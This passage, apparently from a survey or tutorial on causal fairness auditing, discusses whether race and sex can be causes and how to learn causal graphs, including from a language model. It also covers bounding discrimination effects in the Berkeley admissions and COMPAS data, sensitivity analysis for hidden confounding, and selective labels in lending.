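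The perception view does not cover every question about race or sex. *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner, 2007) says it suits "some (but not all)" civil rights concerns. The earlier post calls the effect of gender on salaries nationwide a hard case, because there is no single decision-maker whose perception an analyst could change. Weinberger also points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. Race may affect an applicant's qualifications through years of unequal schooling, but the current employer's perception of the applicant's race did not affect that schooling.

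### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, respond to Holland by treating race as a bundle of elements rather than a single thing. They argue that causal claims may be possible about the elements that researchers can manipulate, and they propose two designs. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment does. The other uses variation within a racial group to measure the effect of a single element. For example, a researcher could give every résumé a Black-sounding name and vary only the neighborhood in the address.

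These designs could give different numbers, and on this view neither number is the effect of race as a whole. The effects of the separate elements also need not add up to a total, since an address may matter more with one name than with another. Wasow and Sen (2025) begin their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, from Holland's motto and ask both what "race" means and whether anyone can assign it at random.

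The political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses the approach, but in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014) he suggests that such experiments change the conditions under which people encounter race, rather than race or its elements. Weinberger objects that a name is a proxy for race and not a part of it. Treating the name as one more element does not explain why the experimenters chose the names so carefully. Swapping Emily for Anne would also manipulate the name but would reveal nothing about race.

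### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that causal graphs misdescribe what race and sex are. A graph with an arrow from sex to department choice treats sex as a trait that exists separately from the choice and causes it. In their view, patterns such as differences in department choice partly constitute sex, meaning that these patterns help make it the social category it is. A cause comes before its effect, whereas a thing and its constituents exist together. For example, hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule but do not cause it.

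The objection concerns modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation in a causal model and leave the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in the resurrection. Modularity implies that if all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They reject this, and they argue similarly about Berkeley that if men and women applied to math departments at equal rates, part of what sex means in our society would have changed, and admissions officers might respond to it differently.

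They support this with the example of someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. This person is being irrational and possibly unkind, but is not committing the distinctive wrong that we call discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social significance. The rejection would be discrimination if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. The direct effect of sex on admission is therefore morally important because of the same social patterns that analysts set aside as indirect effects.

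This argument is conditional, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that a feature is not modular if it partly constitutes the category. They leave to other work a full defense of the view that society constructs race and sex. The argument also mainly concerns changes to a whole society. They accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass, and that an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer. Changing the name on one résumé likewise does not change the social meaning of race. But they deny that holding the rest of the résumé fixed separates race from everything people associate with it.

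### What comes with a name

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this last point in their 2024 paper, which is directed at the perception view. On a thin account, perceiving race means noticing something like skin color or ancestry. On the thick account they defend, it also includes beliefs and stereotypes that affect how the employer interprets everything else. They cite several studies in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records.

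Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with a line on every résumé showing that both of the applicant's parents are doctors, and the gap falls from 4 points to 2.5. On the thin account, the first experiment mixed the effect of class with that of race, and 2.5 points is the better estimate. On the thick account, assumptions about class are part of what employers perceive when they perceive race, so the second experiment removed part of the effect it was meant to measure. The extra line may not even make the applicants seem equal to employers, who may find it more surprising on one résumé than on the other.

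Researchers can study what a name leads employers to believe, but to choose which estimate to use, they also have to decide which of those beliefs an employer may fairly act on. A larger sample would not settle that question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object when researchers present the choice of what to hold fixed as purely statistical, but they do not oppose experiments on discrimination.

They apply this to a study by Gaebler and colleagues (2022), which found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges, prior arrests and other recorded details matched. Gaebler and colleagues saw this as evidence that perceived race has limited effects on charging. But having no prior arrests may indicate more about someone whose group the police arrest more often. If prosecutors had charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same record, someone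 who thinks it is acceptable for prosecutors to consider unequal policing would not see this as discrimination against white people.

### Names as signals of race

Weinberger accepts that race may be a social construct but denies that this rules out causal tests. A similar question is whether a painting sold for a high price because it was authentic. Buyers value authenticity by social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But an experimenter could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The result is informative because listings are normally accurate about whether a painting is authentic.

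The résumé experiment works in the same way. The experimenter changes the name on a résumé from one typical of one racial group to one typical of another, but leaves race itself alone. On this account, the 4 points measure the effect of race as conveyed by a name. The experiment uses names that track race because changing other names could not reveal an effect of race.

The same reasoning applies to a study of traffic stops in which nobody altered a signal. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared racial disparities in stops by day and by night, assuming that darkness blocks the signal by preventing officers from seeing a driver's race. A larger disparity by day would then be evidence that officers take race into account.

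Weinberger concedes that the method fails when the relevant signals are too numerous to list. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, researchers staged a version with the sexes reversed, in which a male actor copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked him less than they had liked Clinton, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction does not show that viewers of the original debate ignored sex, because people interpret a smile differently in men and women. A fairer test might have the man smile less, but then almost any other gesture might need changing too. With all those changes, asking how viewers would have treated Clinton as a man is hardly different from asking how they treat male politicians in general.

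The method suits résumés better than debates because a résumé contains far fewer signals. Even for résumés, Weinberger acknowledges that the account offers no way to separate race from class, so the researcher has to separate them before choosing the names. The account therefore does not determine whether 4 points or 2.5 is the right answer, which is the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann press.

Weinberger's reply is stronger as an argument against abandoning causal tests altogether. The law generally lets an employer reject an applicant out of personal dislike, but not because of race. To enforce that prohibition, a court must be able to tell the two reasons apart. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that a court also needs an account of what race is, but the court would still have to determine whether race affected the decision.

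### What a race coefficient can mean

Many non-experimental studies report a regression coefficient for race, the difference between groups that remains after adjusting for other variables. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) shows that this coefficient can have a causal meaning even if nobody's race changes. If the analyst adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, the coefficient can, under suitable conditions, represent how much inequality would remain if the groups had the same distribution of that status.

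The earlier firm with a hiring gap of 23.6 points illustrates this if region represents early circumstances. If members of group 1 had grown up in the north as often as members of group 0, the gap would be 18 points, the sum of the direct and indirect losses. If they had also earned degrees at the same rates as group 0 in each region, only the direct loss of 10 points would remain.

The imagined interventions now change where people grow up and whether they get a degree, not their group, so Holland's objection does not apply. The auditor instead has to assume that, within each group, nothing unrecorded affects both hiring and either region or degree. VanderWeele and Robinson's *Rejoinder* (2014) explains that the coefficient's meaning depends on whether the analyst adjusts for early-life or later-life socioeconomic status.

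VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger interpretation, in which the coefficient represents the joint effect of skin color, parents' physical appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that we can at least imagine manipulating all of these, and that the analysis adequately controls for confounding.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that what would happen in a world with equal neighborhoods does not necessarily show whether an employer discriminates in this one. That is a good reason not to call the remaining 18 points discrimination, but the number can still help a government deciding whether to invest in poor regions, which needs to know how much inequality would remain after the investment. The constitutive objection could change that forecast. If equal childhoods changed how employers regard group 1, the hiring rates in the calculation would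 change too, and the remaining gap might be smaller than 18 points.

*Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation often fail for race. An auditor can accept this and still estimate the effect of a name or a change in schooling.

### What the analyst has to specify

The views disagree about which quantities an auditor can meaningfully estimate.

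| View | What the résumé experiment estimates | Which other effects survive |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | The effect of a name | Effects of things that could be treatments, such as schooling, but no direct, indirect or spurious effect of race |
| Greiner and Rubin | The effect of perceived race, if the name works only through perception | Effects of perception on a particular decision-maker from a particular time |
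| Sen and Wasow | The effect of exposure to a racial cue | Effects of separate elements, but no single effect of race |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | The effect of a name and everything employers associate with it | No split into direct and indirect effects that could by itself establish discrimination |
| Weinberger | The effect of race as conveyed by a name | Effects along particular paths, where the analyst can say which signals to change |

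Auditors can use some version of the résumé experiment under every view. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports a similar pattern in epidemiology, where many researchers deny that race is a well-defined intervention but some accept that the race stated on a job application can be. Counterfactual fairness is harder to justify, because it depends on the question of what a person's whole record would have been in the other group. Holland rejects that question, and the perception view addresses only how a decision-maker would have responded to the same record if they had perceived the person's group differently.

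"The effect of race on hiring" is therefore too vague to estimate. The analyst has to state who makes the decision, when the intervention occurs, which cue changes, what replaces it and what stays fixed. The analyst also has to state whether the effect includes changes due to beliefs that the cue prompts, such as those about class. In the example, the 4-point estimate is the change in the callback rate when these employers read a Black-sounding name instead of a white-sounding one on an otherwise identical résumé. It includes any change due to what they infer about the applicant's class from the name.

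## What can be concluded when the causal graph is uncertain or common causes are hidden?

Estimating a direct, indirect or spurious effect requires a causal graph. The examples so far took the graph as given, but in practice auditors have to assemble it themselves. Much of it comes from experts who know how schools, employers or courts work. Time order rules out some arrows, since a hiring decision cannot affect where an applicant grew up. Researchers can try to learn the remaining arrows from data, and some have recently asked language models to propose them. All of these sources can be wrong, and none guarantees that the dataset includes every common cause.

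### Learning a graph from data

Many algorithms for learning causal graphs look for conditional independences. Suppose region and hiring are associated, but the association disappears among applicants with the same degree status. The algorithm then concludes that no arrow directly connects region and hiring, which leaves three graphs:

- region → degree → hiring
- region ← degree ← hiring
- region ← degree → hiring

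These graphs are Markov equivalent, so data on the three variables cannot distinguish them. If region and hiring were instead unrelated overall but associated among people with the same degree status, both arrows would have to point to degree, because only a common effect produces this pattern.

*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that background knowledge can shrink such a class of graphs but rarely reduces it to one. In the small example, only one graph remains, because people grow up somewhere before they earn a degree and earn a degree before they apply. With dozens of columns, the direction of some arrows usually remains undecided.

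An auditor can still look for conclusions that hold in every remaining graph. For instance, if a predictor uses only variables that the protected attribute affects in none of these graphs, the attribute has no effect on its predictions, whichever graph is correct. Zuo and colleagues find that discarding all other variables makes predictions notably less accurate, so they also propose a method that keeps those variables and penalizes the attribute's estimated effect on predictions. Both approaches assume no hidden common causes.

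When common causes may be hidden, more causal graphs fit the data. Region and degree might be associated because region affects schooling, or because family wealth affects both where people live and whether they get a degree. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes, and its output marks whether each link could be an arrow, a hidden common cause or either.

These algorithms assume faithfulness, which an accurate score can violate. They also depend on statistical tests, and remove the link between two variables when a test finds no association between them. In a small sample, the test can miss a real association, so the algorithm may remove a causal link that exists.

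*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared a graph drawn with a medical expert to graphs learned from the records of 299 heart failure patients. The expert graph had 27 links. The FCI algorithm found 7 of them and added 4 others. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% under the expert graph and +3.2% under the FCI graph. Neither estimate could be distinguished from zero, so the change of sign may be noise.

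The change in the variables' roles matters more. In the FCI graph, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was the only mediator left, and the others had become confounders. A difference in kidney function between men and women would then count as spurious under the FCI graph but as an effect of gender under the expert graph. The expert graph may be wrong, since it relies on one person's judgment and the medical literature, and it contains loops that the standard methods do not allow.

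### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can propose arrows without any data because it has learned what the variable names mean. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, using a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In this graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the names and descriptions of the variables. The model then judged one pair of variables at a time, listed the effects of one variable at a time, or proposed several complete graphs and merged them.

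Each method was run five times, and the resulting graphs were fitted to 100 simulated records to check whether sex appeared to affect the test score. Under the published graph, the estimated effect was −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.44. In 12 of the 15 runs, the model's graph led to a different conclusion.

Merging complete graphs produced the most accurate graphs on average but led to the wrong conclusion in all five runs. In four of them, sex had no outgoing arrows, so the estimated effect was zero. The model had usually proposed some arrows from sex but deleted them when asked to remove weakly justified ones. Asking the model about pairs of variables usually produced a direct arrow from sex to the test score that the published graph lacks, and in one run the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

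Newer models may produce more accurate graphs, but even a mostly correct graph can lack the one arrow that a fairness audit depends on. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore check whether the graph contained any path that could have allowed one.

Auditors can also report how much their results vary with the causal graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes learning graphs from many resampled versions of the data, with different amounts of background knowledge. For COMPAS, it compares results obtained without background knowledge to results from graphs in which race, age and sex must come before criminal history and the current charge. This comparison shows how strongly a conclusion about fairness depends on the background knowledge, but not which background knowledge is right.

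### The Berkeley admissions case

In the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published an analysis of whether the gap was due to sex discrimination.

Among men and women who had applied to the same department, the gap in admission rates largely disappeared. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. The researchers concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination and attributed the overall gap to social influences on what men and women choose to study. The case became a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

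The statistician William Kruskal objected that a comparison within departments can mislead if something unrecorded, such as applicants' state of residence, affects both which department they apply to and whether they get in. Suppose that 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to a university with two departments, and that half of each sex lives in the university's state.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
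| Easy department, in-state | 4,500 apply, 85% admitted | 2,000 apply, 75% admitted |
| Easy department, out-of-state | 3,000 apply, 35% admitted | 500 apply, 25% admitted |
| Easy department, everyone | 65% admitted | 65% admitted |
| Hard department, in-state | 500 apply, 65% admitted | 3,000 apply, 55% admitted |
| Hard department, out-of-state | 2,000 apply, 15% admitted | 4,500 apply, 5% admitted |
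| Hard department, everyone | 25% admitted | 25% admitted |
| Whole university | 55% admitted | 35% admitted |

Among applicants with the same residence, both departments admit women at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men. But both departments admit in-state applicants more often, and a larger share of the women in each department live in the state, so each department's overall admission rates for men and women are identical. An auditor whose file omits residence would see only the overall rates and, reasoning like Bickel and colleagues, would find no discrimination. With other numbers, a hidden cause could make a fair department look biased.

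### Testing for a direct effect

In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Sourbh Bhadane and colleagues treat fairness as a hypothesis about the causal model and ask whether the admissions records could refute it. Let A be sex (0 for men and 1 for women), W the department and Y the admission decision (1 for admission).

They first assume that sex may affect the choice of department, that both may affect admission, and that there are no hidden common causes. The hypothesis of fairness could then mean that no arrow runs from sex to admission, that changing everyone's sex while fixing their department would leave admission rates the same, or that it would leave every applicant's result the same. In this graph, all three versions lead to the same test. Men and women who apply to the same department must have equal chances:

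P(Y=1 | A=0, W=w) = P(Y=1 | A=1, W=w) for every department w

If the data clearly violate this condition, the auditor can conclude that admissions were unfair. Data that satisfy it don't show that admissions were fair, because sex could still affect individual decisions in ways that cancel out, as in the earlier coin example. Bhadane and colleagues call this second result "undecidable".

They then allow department choice and admission to share a hidden cause, such as residence or skill in a particular field, but still assume that sex shares no hidden cause with either. Even a fair university could now have unequal admission rates for men and women within departments, so the test above no longer works, but a weaker one does.

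Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission. Then, for any given department, each applicant would get the same result as a man or as a woman. The women who apply to department w and get in are some of the people whom w would admit. The men who apply to w and are turned down are some of the people whom w would reject. Since sex is unrelated to the hidden causes, w would admit the same share of all women as of all men. The share of women who apply to w and get in, plus the share of men who apply to w and are turned down, therefore cannot exceed 100%. The same is true with the sexes reversed, so for every department w:

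max_a P(W=w, Y=1 | A=a) + max_a P(W=w, Y=0 | A=a) ≤ 1

These are Judea Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. An instrument is a variable that affects an outcome only by affecting another cause of that outcome. For example, a random offer of treatment may affect health only by affecting who takes the treatment. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it is an instrument that affects admission only through the choice of department.

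Suppose 60% of all women apply to one department and are admitted, while 50% of all men apply to it and are rejected. These shares add up to 110%. They could not exceed 100% unless sex directly affected admission there, even if hidden causes influence both department choice and admission.

The same reasoning gives a range for the size of the effect. Imagine that everyone applied to department w, and compare the admission rate if they were all women with the rate if they were all men. The difference is at least

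P(W=w, Y=1 | A=1) + P(W=w, Y=0 | A=0) − 1

and at most

1 − P(W=w, Y=0 | A=1) − P(W=w, Y=1 | A=0)

In the 110% example, the lower bound is 10 points in favor of women. In the residence example, the true effect is −10 points in both departments, but the range for the easy department is −57.5 to +42.5 points.

The width of the range is 2 − P(W=w | A=0) − P(W=w | A=1), which depends only on the shares of men and women who apply to the department. If 20% of the men and 20% of the women apply, the range is 160 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200.

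### Why the Berkeley verdict is undecidable

Bhadane and colleagues apply the test to the six largest departments, which are the only ones in the widely used version of the data. They start with a flat prior over all possible distributions of sex, department and admission, update it with the records, and draw a million distributions from the posterior. None violates the inequalities, so Bhadane and colleagues put the probability that Berkeley's distribution satisfies them at no less than 1 − 3.69 × 10⁻⁶.

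This near certainty is not evidence that Berkeley was fair, because no pattern of admission decisions could have violated the inequalities. A department can violate its inequality only if the share of men who apply to it and the share of women who apply to it add up to more than 100%, and none of the six departments attracted more than a third of the applicants of either sex. The data would have satisfied the inequalities even if the departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman.

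A more sophisticated test of the same three columns would not help. Bhadane and colleagues prove that whenever data of this kind satisfy the inequalities, some model without a direct effect of sex fits them exactly. Some models with a direct effect fit them too. Kruskal's objection therefore changes the conclusion from "no pattern of discrimination" to undecidable from these data. To make progress, researchers can record the suspected common causes, such as residence, and compare applicants who share them.

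### From a test to a range

When a test cannot determine whether an effect exists, an auditor can ask which effect sizes fit the data. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) defines the best possible range for a quantity as the range from its smallest to its largest value among all causal models that reproduce the distribution of the data.

The first hiring firm invited 52% of group 0 and 28% of group 1, and the groups were the same size. Suppose the auditor allows for any hidden cause. If everyone belonged to group 1, the actual members of group 1 would still have the same results, so at least 14% of all applicants would be invited. The auditor doesn't know how the other half would do, so the rate could be anywhere from 14% to 64%. Similarly, if everyone belonged to group 0, the rate could be anywhere from 26% to 76%. The effect of belonging to group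 1 rather than group 0 could therefore be anywhere from −62 to +38 percentage points.

With a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. Narrowing it requires further assumptions, such as a causal graph that limits which variables can share hidden causes.

A computer can find the range by searching over how common each type of person might be. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, there are four types, as in the coin example, and each can occur in either group, which makes eight unknown shares. The records fix four sums of these shares, and the computer finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with those sums. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows which graphs and questions turn this search into a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly. The accompanying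 software, partialid, lets users combine assumptions and see the resulting range.

### Bounding the effects of race, age and sex in COMPAS

For other problems, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim propose a sampling method in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. It works as follows:

1. FCI learns a class of graphs from the data, including graphs with hidden common causes.
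2. The analyst removes graphs that conflict with background knowledge.
3. For each remaining graph, the algorithm assigns every record a value of the hidden variables, finds equations that reproduce the record, and draws a new distribution for the hidden variables. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. After discarding the early rounds, it calculates the effect in each sampled model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

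Hidden variables can in principle take infinitely many values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a finite number is enough to represent both the data and the effect of interest. For four yes-or-no variables that all share hidden causes, 17 values (2⁴ + 1) are enough. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the method's ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects contained the true values.

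They then applied it to COMPAS scores, with the number of prior offenses and charge severity as the other variables. The table gives their ranges, in percentage points, for the chance of a score above 5.

| | Race (other to Black) | Age (under 30 to over 30) | Sex (female to male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 25.4 | −20.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct effect, measured in the opposite direction | 0 | 3.3 to 45.1 | 0 |
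| Indirect effect | 0 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −2.0 to 16.6 |
| Spurious effect | 23.5 to 27.7 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The narrow range for race provides little information beyond the raw gap, although it looks like the strongest result. The learned graph contains no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the whole raw gap, and the range of 23.5 to 27.7 points reflects only the uncertainty in estimating that gap.

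The two zeros are only as reliable as the graph. Rho and colleagues learned it from data in which every variable had two values. Race was Black or other, the score was above 5 or not, and a defendant had more than two prior offenses or not, so three offenses counted the same as thirty. They acknowledge that a different algorithm or different definitions of the variables could change the results.

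A zero indirect effect is also a strong claim, because it means that race does not affect defendants' recorded offenses or charges in any way that changes their scores. Anyone who believes that police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct would reject this graph, and therefore the conclusion that the whole gap is spurious.

If the graph is right, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should still count against the software, which might infer a defendant's zip code, for example, and use it to the disadvantage of Black defendants. This is a moral argument about which paths are acceptable, like the argument over business necessity.

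### Reading the results for age

The results for age are easy to misread because the table and the text compare the age groups in opposite directions. In the table, the direct effect is the change in an older defendant's chance of a high score if the software treated them as under 30. It is positive, so being young raises the score. In the text, Rho and colleagues report a direct effect between −23.5 and +0.1 points for a change from under 30 to over 30. This also suggests that being young raises the score, although the range just includes zero.

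Other results for age have the opposite sign. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offenses, the estimated total effect of being over 30 is an increase of 2.9 to 36.7 points if the charge is a misdemeanor, and 1.2 to 25.4 points if it is a felony. The direct effect averaged over all defendants lies between −0.4 and +9.8 points, a range that is also mostly positive. These effects are for different people and causal paths, so they can differ without contradiction. But the sampling also failed to converge for young defendants with few prior offenses. The sign of the effect of age is therefore much less certain than it appears from any one of these ranges.

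Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these 95% ranges do not shrink towards a single value as the sample grows, because they also include uncertainty about hidden causes. They leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, even though those models also fit the data. What counts as extreme depends on the distribution from which the sampling starts. An auditor who wants a worst case can instead use the smallest and largest sampled values, as Rho and colleagues suggest.

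More data may narrow such ranges only slightly. Bellot and Dhir trained a neural network on simulated causal models to produce the ranges directly, without being given a graph. When they tested it on systems with two yes-or-no variables, the ranges for various probabilities had an average width of 0.70 with 10 records and 0.63 with 400.

### Limiting the strength of hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strong hidden causes can be. This is a middle ground between assuming there are none, which gives a single number, and allowing any hidden cause, which often gives a range too wide to use. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026), a parameter Γ sets this limit and so controls the width of the range.

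In a common version, Γ limits how much a hidden factor u can tell us about a person's group once we know their recorded characteristics z:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A=1 | z, u) / odds(A=1 | z) ≤ Γ

If Γ=1, the hidden factor is unrelated to group among people with the same recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounding. If Γ=2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds that someone belongs to group 1.

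Suppose a firm hires 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 among applicants from the same region with the same degree status. If there is no hidden confounding, being in group 1 lowers these applicants' chance of being hired by 10 percentage points. But group 1's members may be less likely to have some unrecorded quality that the firm values. At Γ=1.25, applicants whom the firm would reject even as members of group 0 could be up to 1.25 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. They make up 40% of group 0, so they could make up 50% of group 1, which would explain the whole gap.

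| Γ | Hiring rate for group 1's members if the firm treated them as group 0 | Disadvantage due to group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 points |
| 1.1 | 56% to 63.6% | 6 to 13.6 points |
| 1.25 | 50% to 68% | 0 to 18 points |
| 1.5 | 40% to 73.3% | −10 to 23.3 points |

The finding of a disadvantage holds at Γ=1.1 but not at Γ=1.25. If half of these applicants belong to group 1, a Γ of 1.25 means that group 1's share could range from 44% to 56% among applicants with a particular value of the hidden factor, which is a modest imbalance. However, the hidden factor could explain the whole gap at Γ=1.25 only if it also determined exactly whom the firm hires. Real factors such as family wealth predict hiring less well, so they would need a stronger association with group to explain the whole gap.

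In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) extend this approach to direct, indirect and spurious effects. They allow for hidden causes that connect the protected attribute with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. In one simulation, they trained three models and calculated the range of each effect on the predictions.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
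|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained for fairness, ignoring hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained for fairness in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

For the first model, neither range includes zero, so hidden causes of the assumed strength cannot fully account for either effect. The third model performs best because the researchers trained it to keep even the extremes of each range close to zero. The researchers could also check the ranges against the true effects because the data were simulated. The ranges contained the true effects only when the assumed Γ was large enough.

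Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of US inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the model trained for the worst case predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true effects here, so the result shows that the method changes the predictions but not that the new predictions are causally fair.

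The method also does not address Kruskal's objection. As Bhadane and colleagues point out, the hidden causes in this analysis all involve the protected attribute, whereas residence affects department choice and admission without being related to sex. An auditor could set Γ to any value and still miss that kind of cause.

### Choosing the limit

The auditor can't estimate the strength of the hidden causes from the records, so they have to justify Γ another way. Schröder and colleagues describe two options. One is to compare the hidden causes with a recorded variable, for example by arguing that no unrecorded factor is likely to matter more than an offender's criminal history. The other is to increase Γ until the range includes zero and report that Γ, which is 1.25 in the hiring example. Readers can then judge whether hidden causes that strong are plausible.

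*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds this check into a compliance ruling, with a violation threshold of 0.05. In one audited case, the lower end of the 95% interval never falls below about 0.21 as the assumed strength of hidden confounding rises from 0 to 1.5 on the paper's own scale, so the ruling of noncompliance stands across that range. Stronger confounding could still change the ruling, and the paper claims robustness only to "modest levels" of hidden confounding.

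Assuming a limit on confounding can make a range much more informative without any new data. Bellot gives an example in which an offer encourages people to enroll in a program, and estimates the share of people who received no offer but would have had a good outcome if they had enrolled. The graph and the data alone place this share between 21.5% and 46.8%. If we also assume that hidden causes change the odds of enrollment by at most a factor of three, the share is between 25.1% and 37.0%. This range is less than half as wide, but it is justified only if the factor-of-three limit is.

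Auditors cannot avoid this kind of dependence by using only observational criteria such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied sensitivity analysis to the most common of these criteria, using three types of classifier and 14 standard datasets. They found that even minor biases in a dataset, such as measurement errors, can greatly change the result of a fairness assessment.

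## What if outcomes are recorded only for some people?

Sometimes the decision being audited determines which outcomes are recorded. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (or "label") is available only for people who received a particular decision. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university that sees semester grades only for the students it admits.

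Suppose a lender approves 60% of the applicants in a group, and 10% of those approved default, which is 6% of the group. The other 40% never received a loan, so their outcomes are unknown. If all of them would have repaid, the group's default rate would be 6%, and if all of them would have defaulted, it would be 46%. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of applicants the lender rejects.

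Demographic parity avoids the problem because it does not depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. Equalized odds is affected because it compares approval rates among people with the same outcome. Suppose 300 people from each group apply for a loan. The lender approves 180 from group 0, of whom 18 default, and 120 from group 1, of whom 30 default. The table shows one possible set of outcomes for group 0's rejected applicants and two for group 1's.

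| | Group 0 | Group 1, first possibility | Group 1, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 162 | 90 | 90 |
| Approved and defaulted | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 18 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 102 | 170 | 90 |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 15% | 15% | 25% |

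The lender's records are the same under both possibilities. Under the first, the lender satisfies equalized odds exactly. Under the second, it rejects half of the people in group 1 who would repay, compared with a tenth of those in group 0 who would.

Such records can still rule out some claims. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and 10% of the approved applicants default in each. Equalized odds then cannot hold, whatever the rejected applicants would have done. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay and f the rate among people who would default. If both groups had the same t and f, then

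- in group 0, 54%/t + 6%/f = 100%
- in group 1, 36%/t + 4%/f = 100%

In each line, the first term is the share of the group that would repay and the second is the share that would default. The left side of the second line is two-thirds of the left side of the first, so the two sides cannot both equal 100%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a criterion for whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm one of the best available compromises between accuracy and demographic parity.

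### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender can get a single number instead of a range by training a model on approved applicants and using it to predict how rejected applicants would have done. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two versions. One uses predictions only for rejected applicants, and the other uses them for everyone, replacing known outcomes with estimated risks.

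Both versions work if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would default at the same rate. This assumption fails if loan officers also respond to something not recorded in the file, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment. A lender that follows a strict cutoff avoids that problem but violates positivity, because it approves nobody below the cutoff. Predictions for those applicants depend entirely on how the model extrapolates from applicants above it.

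A more reliable solution is to make some decisions at random. Suppose the lender would normally reject 2,000 applicants, but it approves 100 of them by lottery and 40 of those 100 default. The estimated default rate among all 2,000 is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the 2,000 make up 40% of the group, the group's default rate is about 6% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%, with a margin of about 4 points. But the lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on.

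All of these methods assume that each rejected applicant has a definite outcome that we don't see. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes this assumption from the view that an outcome exists only if the applicant is approved and is undefined for everyone else.

### When a decision changes the outcome

In other cases, everyone has a recorded outcome, but the decision has changed some of those outcomes. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) imagine teachers who use a model to predict which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes.

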